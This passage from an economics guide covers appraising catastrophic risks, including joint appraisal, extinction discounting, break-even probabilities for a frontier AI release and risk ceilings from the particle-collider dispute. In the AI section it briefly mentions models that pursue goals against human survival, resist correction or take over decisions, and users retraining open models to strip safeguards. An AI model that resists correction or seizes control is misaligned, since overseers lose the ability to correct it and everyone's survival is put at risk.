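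Weitzman had included a cap of his own, and argued that it replaces an infinite answer with an arbitrary one. His cap was a minimum level of consumption that depends on the value of survival. If civilisation is worth 1,000 times a period's consumption, people with a risk aversion of 2 would give up 83 per cent of that consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of losing it. If it is worth 100 times, roughly the ratio of the value of a statistical life to a year's consumption, the same formula gives 33 per cent, and nobody has a good way to choose between the two values.

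The critics are right that the theorem does not require societies to spend everything they have on prevention. But even when an appraisal has a finite answer, that answer can depend almost entirely on the worst outcomes, and the critics' replies do not solve this problem. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than the technicalities.

### Why large risks need a joint appraisal

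Weitzman listed about half a dozen other possible disasters, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, and thought each might deserve its own analysis. Martin and Pindyck proved that separate analyses can lead to the wrong decisions when the risks are large.

Suppose averting one catastrophe is worth 60 per cent of consumption and costs 20 per cent, while averting another is worth 20 per cent and costs 10 per cent. Each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But at a risk aversion of 3, averting both is worth only 61.7 per cent. Once people have given up 60 per cent to avert the first, averting the second is worth only about 4 per cent of what remains, less than the 10 per cent it costs. The first sacrifice leaves people poorer, so a further tax hurts more and there is less for the second catastrophe to destroy.

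If risk aversion is above 1, dangers that nobody removes instead increase the value of averting the others, because people who may already be poor suffer more from each further loss.

Let w be the largest share of consumption that people would give up for good to avert a catastrophe, τ the share it would actually cost, and η relative risk aversion. Martin and Pindyck convert both shares into changes in wellbeing:

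- benefit B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1
- cost K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest score, which is (1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s), where B is the benefit of averting each catastrophe in the set and K reflects the cost. Because the benefits are added while the cost terms are multiplied, each further project needs a larger benefit to justify the same cost.

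In one of their examples, averting the first of three catastrophes is worth 50 per cent of consumption and costs 33 per cent. Averting either of the other two is worth 37.5 per cent and costs 20 per cent. At a risk aversion of 2, averting only the first scores 1.33, averting all three scores 1.37, and averting only the other two scores 1.41. At this level of risk aversion, a score of 1.41 means that people are as well off as if consumption were 41 per cent higher every year and nobody had averted anything. An appraiser who began with the best single project, averting the first catastrophe, would never reach the best set, because that set leaves it out.

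Martin and Pindyck also tried the rule on seven real dangers, assuming that society could eliminate each one at the cost shown.

| Catastrophe | Average number per 100 years | Average fall in consumption | Cost of averting | Worth at risk aversion 2 | Worth at risk aversion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe virus | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, accept | 18.0%, avert |
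| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 6% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, accept |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, accept |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, accept | 2.0%, accept |

At either level of risk aversion, averting each of the seven catastrophes is worth the cost when appraised alone, but averting all of them is never the best choice. At a risk aversion of 4, the separate values add up to 91 per cent of consumption, while averting all seven together is worth 44 per cent. Higher risk aversion favours action on the climate catastrophe, which is rare but severe, over action on bioterrorism, which is more frequent but milder. Martin and Pindyck describe the estimates as speculative. Floods, storms and earthquakes have long records, but the figures for nuclear terrorism are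 a few people's judgements.

Joint appraisal matters less when risk aversion is low, and when it is exactly 1, each catastrophe can be judged separately. In a test with eight hypothetical catastrophes, whose costs and benefits ranged up to half of consumption, the ordinary rule gave the right set to avert only up to a risk aversion of about 1.1. When every cost and benefit was a tenth as large, it worked up to 2.2. A British appraiser who uses the recommended figure of 1.25 can therefore appraise projects that cost a few per cent of consumption separately, if there are not too many. Many small projects still need to be appraised together. At a risk aversion of 2, if averting each of a large number of identical catastrophes is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent, society should avert about 17 of them and accept the rest.

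### Whether the danger of extinction justifies impatience

Extinction would also cut off the future benefits of every other project. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who recognise the risk of extinction may become less willing to prevent it.

In this model, humanity has a chance M of going extinct each year, and each person has a separate chance m of dying. A purely selfish person discounts the future for both risks, at a rate of about m + M. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can hedge against their own death, because their family can still enjoy what they leave. If births exactly replace deaths, extinction is the only remaining reason to discount, and the rate is M.

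If m is 2 per cent and M is 0.1 per cent, a benefit of $100 due in 50 years is worth about $35 today to the selfish person and $95 to the one who cares about descendants. If M rises to 1 per cent, the values fall to $22 and $61. Descendants are only a partial hedge if people value them for shared genes, since a child carries half of each parent's genes. Even many descendants are no hedge against extinction, because it ends every family at once.

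A higher M therefore lowers the present value of all future benefits, including those from protection against extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

The argument is incomplete as a description of behaviour. Growiec and Prettner derive it from theory and do not measure whether people who come to fear extinction save or invest less. They also say that governments now act as if the risk were close to zero, and in their model a society that believed this would be patient. Their other explanation, that people dismiss dangers that have never happened, fits the present neglect better. The paradox is more plausible as a prediction about individuals who start to take the danger seriously but cannot reduce it on their own.

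A government that could reduce the danger needs a different calculation. The value of the whole future is roughly yearly wellbeing divided by the discount rate. The table sets yearly wellbeing at 6, includes later generations, and adds a discount rate of 0.5 per cent for other reasons.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Value of the future | Gain from cutting the risk by 0.1 points | Gain from halving it | Gain from removing it |
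|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 200 | 91 | 200 |
| 1% | 400 | 29 | 200 | 800 |

A permanent cut of 0.1 points is worth much less in the more dangerous world, because something else will probably end the future it protects. The paradox is therefore a sound reason to spend less on a programme that removes a small, fixed part of the danger. But halving or removing the whole danger is worth more when the danger is greater, so the paradox does not justify neglecting the main threat.

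Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for interventions that people believe will lower the risk. This exception is the normal case in appraising prevention programmes, since their purpose is to lower the risk. The appraiser should use the lower risk in the calculation with the programme and the higher risk in the calculation without it. Using one fixed rate for both would repeat the mistake of treating the old British catastrophe allowance as a measure of what prevention is worth.

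### Signs of a non-marginal loss, and what to do instead

An appraiser should stop using ordinary methods if any of these is true:

- The project changes someone's risk of death by more than about 1 percentage point. At 5 points, the ordinary rule already overstates the payment by 16 per cent.
- The project changes consumption per head by more than a few per cent, either alone or together with other projects under consideration.
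- The estimated benefit is more than the people affected could pay.
- The project changes the chance that humanity survives, or the long-run rate of growth, by enough to alter the discount rate.
- The answer keeps changing as the appraiser includes rarer and worse outcomes.

Freeman and Groom recommend comparing total wellbeing with and without the project for the most complex British projects. Suppose a programme would permanently cut consumption by 10 per cent and reduce a one-off risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent. Average wellbeing is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 without the programme and 0.95 × (6 + ln 0.9), or about 5.6, with it, so the programme passes. People would give up as much as 27 per cent of consumption for it, compared with 30 per cent under the ordinary rule.

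**Large risks should be appraised together.** The first step is to drop any project that costs more than it is worth on its own, since Martin and Pindyck proved that such a project never belongs in the best set. The next step is to score every combination of the remaining projects. Seven projects have 128 combinations, including doing nothing, and a spreadsheet can handle that many.

**Appraisers should report how the result depends on the tail.** Nordhaus describes a test for building rules near an earthquake fault. The appraiser starts with earthquakes that have at least a 1 per cent chance each year, then repeats the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the recommended distance from the fault soon stops changing, the tail hardly matters. If it settles only slowly, the appraiser must include very rare earthquakes. If it never settles, the recommendation depends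 on assumptions about the worst outcomes, and the appraiser should show the result for several values of survival and several probabilities. The programme in the example above passes as long as a year of life is worth more than about two years' consumption. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the programme passes if it cuts the risk by at least 1.6 percentage points.

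## Appraise the release of a frontier AI model

A frontier AI release makes one of the most capable AI models available outside the company that built it. People who fear a catastrophe worry mainly that someone could use a model to design a deadly virus, or that a future model could pursue goals that conflict with human survival and resist correction. Users who retrain a published model can weaken its safeguards against misuse, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the existential risk (the chance of extinction or permanent ruin for humanity) that each frontier company may run, for example to 1 per cent a month.

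Others think the danger is exaggerated. Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a powerful AI with no concern for people would usually gain more by trading with them, or by taking part of what they produce, than by destroying them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists estimates of the chance of extinction that range from zero, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100 per cent, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

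Because estimates of the risk differ so widely, an appraiser should start with the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which a release's expected harm equals its expected benefit. Calculating it requires values for the benefits and the lives at stake, but not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Who gains and who is exposed

Suppose a release is worth $10 to each of the world's 8 billion people, after ordinary costs, and would kill everyone if it went wrong. This example values a statistical life at $1 million, about a tenth of the American figure, because most people earn much less than Americans.

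break-even probability = benefit per person / value of a life = $10 / $1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

The totals give the same answer. The benefit is $80 billion and the loss would be $8,000 trillion, so at a probability of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss equals the benefit.

Population cancels out of this calculation only if each extra person gains as much as everyone else. With 16 billion people, the total benefit and the total loss would then both double, and the break-even would still be 1 in 100,000. If the benefit were instead a fixed $80 billion that people had to divide, doubling the population would halve each share to $5 and lower the break-even to 1 in 200,000.

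The break-even risk moves in proportion to the inputs. It rises to 1 in 10,000 if the release is worth $100 per person, or if failure would kill one person in ten instead of everyone. It falls to 1 in a million if a life is worth $10 million. Counting future generations, which this calculation leaves out, would lower the break-even risk further.

### Whose losses count

Companies and governments decide whether to release a model, and each may count only part of the world's gain and part of its loss.

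| Who decides | Gain counted | Loss counted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | $80 billion | 8 billion lives | 1 in 100,000 |
| A country with 30% of the gain and 4% of the people | $24 billion | 320 million lives | 7.5 in 100,000 |
| A company that earns $5 billion | $5 billion | $1 trillion of its shareholders' equity | 500 in 100,000, or 1 in 200 |

The country gains $75 per resident, so it accepts 7.5 times as much risk as the world should. If the true risk is 5 in 100,000, the release makes the country's residents $8 billion better off in expectation and everyone else $328 billion worse off.

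If the country gave foreigners' gains and losses even a tenth of the weight it gives its own residents', its break-even would fall from 7.5 to 2.7 in 100,000. The break-even also depends on the value the country places on its residents' lives. A rich country that used $10 million per life would accept a risk of only 0.75 in 100,000, which is stricter than the world's figure.

The company accepts 500 times as much risk as the world should, because it can lose no more than it owns. At a risk of 1 in 200, the expected loss to the world is 40 million lives, valued at $40 trillion, against a benefit of $80 billion. A company with less to lose accepts even more risk. If its equity were only $10 billion, it would accept a 1-in-2 chance of catastrophe for a $5 billion profit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the related point that the owners and managers of AI start-ups probably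 feel pressure to keep the business alive as well as to win the market.

A company can also be too cautious, since it ignores what users gain. If it could keep only $5 million of the $80 billion, it would reject any risk above 1 in 200,000, which is half the break-even risk for the world.

The owners would die in the catastrophe too, and counting their own lives makes some of them much more careful. An investor with $50,000 of shares gains $250 from the release. If that investor values their own life at $10 million, they should accept a risk of at most about 2.5 in 100,000. A founder who owns a tenth of the company gains $500 million and would lose $100 billion of shares in the catastrophe. Adding $10 million for the founder's life leaves the highest acceptable risk at almost exactly 1 in 200. Spreading ownership over more people therefore makes the owners more cautious, because each gains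 less from the release but would still lose their life in a catastrophe.

People's interest in their own survival is thus a weak safeguard when a few of them hold large stakes. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a forum post, similarly suggests that selfish actors who value their survival should be willing to take larger gambles than humanity as a whole.

### Compared with what

Absolute risk is the total danger the world faces, and marginal risk is what one release adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a report from the research institute GovAI, lists several baselines in use or under discussion, including human performance, the models available at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure, and it is the right measure for a model that only provides what anyone can already get easily, since withholding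 that model would protect nobody.

The measure misleads when developers decide at about the same time. Suppose either of two similar releases would create a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe on its own, but the second would add only 0.1 percentage points because the dangerous abilities would already be available. If each developer assumes the other will go ahead, each counts only 0.1 percentage points. Their figures add up to 0.2 percentage points, but the two releases together create a risk of 1.1 per cent.

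Both developers can make this mistake even if they count everyone's gains and losses. In the next table, the first release brings benefits that would justify a 0.8 per cent risk, and the second adds benefits that would justify another 0.15 per cent.

| Decision | Risk added | Risk the benefits justify | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer releases and the other does not | 1% | 0.8% | Reject |
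| A developer releases after its rival | 0.1% | 0.15% | Accept |
| Both decide together | 1.1% | 0.95% | Reject |

Both developers will release if each expects the other to. If each expects the other to hold back, neither will release, and the world avoids a risk that isn't worth taking. With these numbers, a developer releases once it thinks its rival is at least 80 per cent likely to do so. Because the outcome depends on these expectations, a credible promise to wait could be more useful than a better estimate of the risk.

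An appraiser should measure a model's benefit and risk against the same baseline. If a rival's model can do the same things, releasing the new model adds little risk but also little benefit. Comparing its full benefit with only its added risk therefore overstates the case for release.

A fixed baseline would stop the danger from disappearing from risk assessments. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) gives the industry's objection that a fixed standard could handicap a developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

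That objection has some force for a company that cannot influence its rivals. But matching a rival's weaker safeguards can still add to the danger. For example, GovAI notes that accidents such as harmful health advice become more common as more people use the less protected models.

Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. Railways can use this rule because their baseline is stable. In AI, each release can become part of the baseline for the next, so the total risk can grow even if every developer passes the test. It also grows with the number of developers. The forum post *Marginal Risk Is BS* points out that if ten companies each add 1 per cent to the risk in a month, the total rises by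 about 10 per cent.

A race can make this much worse. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) presents a draft model in which two teams compete and the loser ends up with 70 per cent of the winner's consumption. The leading team has only a small advantage, so it pushes ahead until its rival gives up. The chance of extinction is then about 75 per cent, against 33 per cent if a single planner decided. People are also worse off on average than they would be without AI. The inputs are illustrative, and the result disappears when the leader's advantage is large enough.

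A regulator with authority over both developers should use the joint figure of 1.1 per cent. A developer that cannot influence its rival can reasonably base its decision on the added risk, but it should also report the joint figure and how likely it thinks the rival is to proceed.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

The $10 release would leave everyone about as rich as before. Some people expect advanced AI to make everyone many times richer, which calls for the method for large changes. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk such gains could justify. If d is the risk and u turns consumption into wellbeing, with death counting as zero, the rule is to accept the risk if:

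(1 − d) × u(new consumption) ≥ u(old consumption)

The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − u(old)/u(new). The table below applies this rule to an immediate 55-fold rise in consumption. In it, c is consumption as a multiple of its present level, and a year of life is worth six years' consumption. The 1.25 in the table is the figure Freeman and Groom recommended for Britain.

| Relative risk aversion | Wellbeing | Wellbeing after a 55-fold rise | Largest acceptable risk |
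|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 10.0 | 40% |
| 1.25 | 10 − 4/c^0.25 | 8.5 | 30% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6.98 | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.50 | 8% |

Every row starts from a wellbeing of 6, but the formulas differ in how much wealth can raise it. At a risk aversion of 2, wellbeing can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above 1 in 7. At a risk aversion of 1, wellbeing has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in wealth can justify almost any risk.

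The 55-fold rise comes from a simple model in the 2023 working-paper version of Jones's article, in which AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. Another year of growth is worth 10 per cent of a year's consumption, while the added extinction risk takes away 1 per cent of the value of a year of life. Using AI is therefore worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

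At a risk aversion of 1, the best time to stop using AI is after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the accumulated risk is about 1 in 3. At a risk aversion of 2, life becomes more valuable so quickly that the best time to stop is after four and a half years, with consumption 57 per cent higher and an accumulated risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the best choice at either level of risk aversion is not to use AI at all. Jones described the yearly risks as "completely made up", so the results show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and are not a basis for choosing a particular level of risk.

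The limits are lower in a more detailed version of the model, in which the extinction risk is a single event at the start, the gains arrive gradually, and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year even without AI.

| Relative risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite at once | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
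| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Ordinary growth explains much of the difference from the previous table. People who turn down the gamble still become richer, but more slowly, so they give up less than people whose consumption would otherwise never rise. At a risk aversion of 2, this lowers the limit for infinite consumption from 14 per cent to 7.

These limits apply to AI as a whole and would be far too high for a single model. A release that permanently raised everyone's consumption by 1 per cent would justify a risk of only about 1 in 600, at every level of risk aversion in the table. A developer that claims a share of the 55-fold gain for its next model has to show that the gain depends on that release.

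In the model, everyone also shares the growth equally, although people at different incomes would set different limits on the risk they accept. At a risk aversion of 2, someone with average American consumption would accept a risk of up to 7.7 per cent to double it. Someone with half as much would accept up to 16.7 per cent, and someone with twice as much only 3.7 per cent. If the gains go mainly to the rich, poorer people will gain the least, even though they would accept the most risk to double their consumption.

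Jones is catastrophe-neutral, like standard appraisal, and acknowledges that many people disagree. His model also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting. In an interview for *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Stanford GSB Insights, 2024), he cautioned that none of his results were predictive or prescriptive.

### Longer lives

The limits in the last column of the table are much higher because extra years of life, unlike extra dollars, do not lose value as people get richer. In the model, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With another 1 per cent a year of discounting, the value of a life is proportional to 1/0.02 without AI and 1/0.015 with it. The limit is therefore 1 − 0.015/0.02, or 25 per cent, before counting any rise in consumption. That accounts for most of the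 29 per cent limit at a risk aversion of 2.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit. When Jones discounted the future less, the limit for infinite consumption at a risk aversion of 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But with the halved death rate, the limit rose from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer.

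A limit of 91 per cent should make an appraiser suspicious of the comparison behind it, which assumes that a world that declines the gamble never halves its death rate by other means. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same improvement a century later, AI would only bring it forward, and the acceptable risk would be much smaller. The limit is most useful when a developer can show that a particular model would save lives soon and that no safer option would.

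### What to spend on making AI safer

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given. The paper begins with the pandemic in 2020, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

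The model then asks what share of GDP to spend each year until the danger arrives. Its main assumptions are:

- The one-off risk of extinction is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The danger arrives after ten years.
- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. Because every input is uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the risk varying between 0 and 2 per cent and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. Spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was best in 65 per cent of them, and spending nothing was best in 33 per cent. The best level averaged 8.1 per cent across the simulations. Giving some weight to one future generation raised the 65 per cent figure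 to 84 per cent.

These shares reflect the ranges chosen for the inputs, not the odds that spending is worthwhile. The assumptions about how well spending works matter as much as the size of the risk, but no data support them.

The baseline also fails a direct comparison of cost and benefit. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, it lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft appears to count the cost as a share of one year's income, although the spending lasts ten years. If so, its figures for the best level of spending are much too high.

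The general argument still holds if the risk is higher or the spending is more effective. With the same assumptions about effectiveness, the first dollar spent breaks even at a risk of about 2.5 per cent. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions about their programme, each dollar is about 20 times as effective as in Jones's baseline. An appraiser should therefore look for evidence on what particular safety measures achieve before deciding what share of GDP to spend.

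Safety spending can also make a failing release pass. Suppose the $10 release has a risk of 2 in 100,000. Its expected harm is $20 a head, so it fails by $10. If safety work costing $3 a head would cut the risk to 0.5 in 100,000, the expected harm would fall to $5 a head, and the release would pass by $2 after paying for the safety work.

### Why another model allows almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner model an AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over the important decisions. This can cause extinction immediately if the AI's goals conflict with human welfare, or later if its goals drift and nobody can correct them. Jones's one-off risk covers only the first case. Growiec and Prettner find that if AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 per cent at a risk aversion of 1, but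 only about 1 in 100,000 at a risk aversion of 2.

Most of the gap between this last figure and Jones's results comes from the value placed on survival. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to stay alive. Their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. At a risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption. Jones values a year of life at six years' consumption, and the next table shows the limits recalculated with his value.

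| Relative risk aversion | Limit in the paper | Limit if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 2 | About 1 in 100,000 | 8% |

In both papers, therefore, the limit falls as risk aversion rises, but the figure of 1 in 100,000 is not good evidence that it falls nearly to zero. That figure matches the break-even for the $10 release only by coincidence.

The findings about delayed extinction depend on the same assumption. At a risk aversion of 2, Growiec and Prettner find that if AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, people should accept it only if extinction came at least 379 years later. If the danger grew steadily with consumption, people should never accept it. A lower value of life would weaken both results. The paper is still right that a release can be safe at first and dangerous later, and an appraiser who counts only the immediate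 risk will miss the later danger.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate that people with a risk aversion of 1 would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to avoid a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. The estimate applies to a world where consumption grows by 30 per cent a year, so someone who gave up that share would reach each level of consumption only about seven years later than otherwise. We can learn little from this figure about what people could afford before that growth begins.

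Thompson objects that research of this kind assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human welfare, would harm people. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the AI, they cannot move to a rival AI that treats them better, and the AI cares little about the future. If any of these conditions fails, the AI does better by leaving people enough to keep producing.

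This argument lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe but does not change the break-even point. It also depends on people producing something useful to the AI. In the economy that Growiec and Prettner describe, machines do all the work better than people, so people would have little to trade or withhold. The argument also does not apply to someone who uses an AI model to make a virus.

### What delay costs

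All these calculations treat refusing a release as safe, but people will keep dying of diseases that a better model might help to cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only people alive today, it concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

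A simple case shows why the break-even risks are so high. Suppose success would leave every survivor with 200 years to live. People who cared only about their expected years of life would accept a risk of death of up to 95 per cent if they had 10 years left, and up to 68 per cent if they had 65 years left. A single break-even risk for everyone hides the disagreement between the old and the sick, who gain most from speed, and the young, who have most to lose.

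The conclusion depends heavily on counting only the living. Bostrom sets aside the question of what timing would minimise existential risk, and says that other factors matter for deciding what is best overall. In the essay *Full Speed Ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He writes that the head of one AI company has more influence than almost anyone else over whether Häggström himself will live to 65. Unlike a patient offered surgery, people exposed to a release cannot refuse the risk.

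The surgery comparison can also justify waiting. If AI would halve a yearly death rate of 1 per cent, each year of delay exposes living people to an extra 0.5 per cent risk of death. Ignoring lost income, another year's wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.5 percentage points. Suppose the risk is 4 per cent and each year of safety work halves it. The first year cuts the risk by 2 points and the second by 1, so both are worth the wait. A third would cut it by 0.5 points, which only offsets the added risk of death from the delay.

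*‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension*, an online post that develops Jones's model, considers how long to pause before using AI. Its original calculations contained an error, and the corrected code, published in August 2025, shows that a pause is the best choice in some cases. An appraisal of a release should therefore compare releasing now with both releasing later and never releasing, and count only the benefits that would be lost through the delay.

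## Set a limit when the probability cannot be estimated well

A break-even probability settles a decision only if the appraiser can tell whether the true risk is above or below it. For the $10 release in the previous section, the break-even probability was 1 in 100,000. If informed people's estimates of the risk range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10, the expected loss ranges from 10 cents to $100,000 per person, and the calculation gives no clear answer.

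The appraiser can instead set a ceiling, a probability of catastrophe that no project may exceed, whatever its benefits. A break-even probability is also a limit, but it rises with the benefits that a project's supporters claim. Officials can agree on a fixed ceiling before anyone has money or a career at stake. Developers still have to show that the risk is below the ceiling, but this is often easier than estimating the risk. However, a ceiling can block projects whose benefits justify their risk.

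### The particle collider dispute

In 1999, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States were preparing to collide gold nuclei in the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that it could create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert other matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this was impossible. Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. One group reasoned from the Moon's survival, and the other from how often astronomers see stars explode.

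The second group concluded that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied this limit by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. On the Moon group's most cautious assumptions, the limit was 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so these limits alone were not enough to establish that it was safe.

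The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd", but standard appraisal uses it too. Kent also claimed that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives. That holds for anyone who is neutral about catastrophe or averse to it, but many people in the surveys described earlier were neither.

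These limits were the highest risks consistent with the evidence from nature, not estimates of the actual risk, which was probably zero. Kent's test for such a limit is whether we would still go ahead if the true risk were that high.

Some of the physicists misread their own results. The second group wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade, running it that long would allow a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. The Moon group at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped the phrase after Kent objected.

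The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the risk were as high as the limit allows, cosmic rays would have created an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon since it formed. As Kent points out, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. To rule out a risk with 95 per cent confidence, that chance must fall to 5 per cent, which requires an average of three strangelets. This raises the limit from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, or 180,000 expected deaths.

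All the limits depend on assumptions about how strangelets would form and behave. Suppose the assumptions behind the lowest published figures have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if they were. This possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, five times the limit that Kent criticised.

### Ceilings based on risks that society already accepts

Scientists have sometimes chosen a ceiling for themselves. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the risk of global catastrophe had exceeded 3 in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, suggested that Compton made up the figure "off the top of his head". Kent wanted society to agree on ceilings in advance, with advice from experts who have no stake in the project, and derived one from existing British policy:

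1. Guidelines for radioactive waste sites told operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below 1 in a million. A typical accident would kill about five people.
2. Five deaths at a probability of 1 in a million make 0.000005 expected deaths a year.
3. For an event that would kill 6 billion people to cause no more expected deaths than that, its probability must be below about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.
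4. If 10 billion people live at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, extinction would cost 10¹⁷ lives. Counting them lowers the ceiling to about 1 in 10²² a year.

The third step matters most. The guidelines limit the risk to each exposed person, so they would allow a 1-in-a-million yearly risk of killing everyone, because no individual's risk would exceed the limit. Kent compares total expected deaths instead, which makes the ceiling about a billion times stricter. His comparison suits a shared risk better, because the total cost of such a risk grows with the number of people exposed. An appraiser who takes a ceiling from another field should check whether it limits the risk to each person or to everyone together.

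The result also depends on which accepted risk the appraiser starts from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites an American aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. For one aircraft that carries 200 people and flies at all times, Kent's method gives a ceiling of about 2 in 10¹³ a year for a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion. For 10,000 such aircraft, the ceiling rises to about 2 in a billion a year. It is hard to say whether a new technology should be compared with one waste site, one aircraft or a whole industry.

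### What a ceiling gives up

Kent considered the objection that his ceilings count the possible harm from a risk but ignore the benefits of taking it, and called it partially fair. He thought it did not affect the comparison with 120 certain deaths, because people would reject those deaths even knowing what physicists might discover with the collider. But he conceded that a ceiling of 1 in 10¹⁵ may be too strict, since basic research has some chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives. If that chance is 1 in a billion and the discovery would save a million people, the research saves 0.001 lives on average, enough to offset a risk of extinction more than 150 times as high as the ceiling.

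Very low ceilings can also be expensive. If the $10 release had a risk of 1 in 10¹⁴, the expected loss for the whole world would be $80, at $1 million a life. A ceiling of 1 in 10¹⁵ would block the release, and the world would give up $80 billion to avoid an expected loss of $80. No developer could prove that a risk was so small, so the ceiling would in practice be a ban.

Kent thought critics were too quick to call strict ceilings unworkable. Further theoretical work and some cautious early experiments could have substantially lowered the upper bounds on the collider's estimated risk, but would have caused a delay.

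People at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a looser rule, the asteroid test, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. The test also doesn't account for the number of projects, so a hundred technologies that each just passed it would together be a hundred times as dangerous as asteroids.

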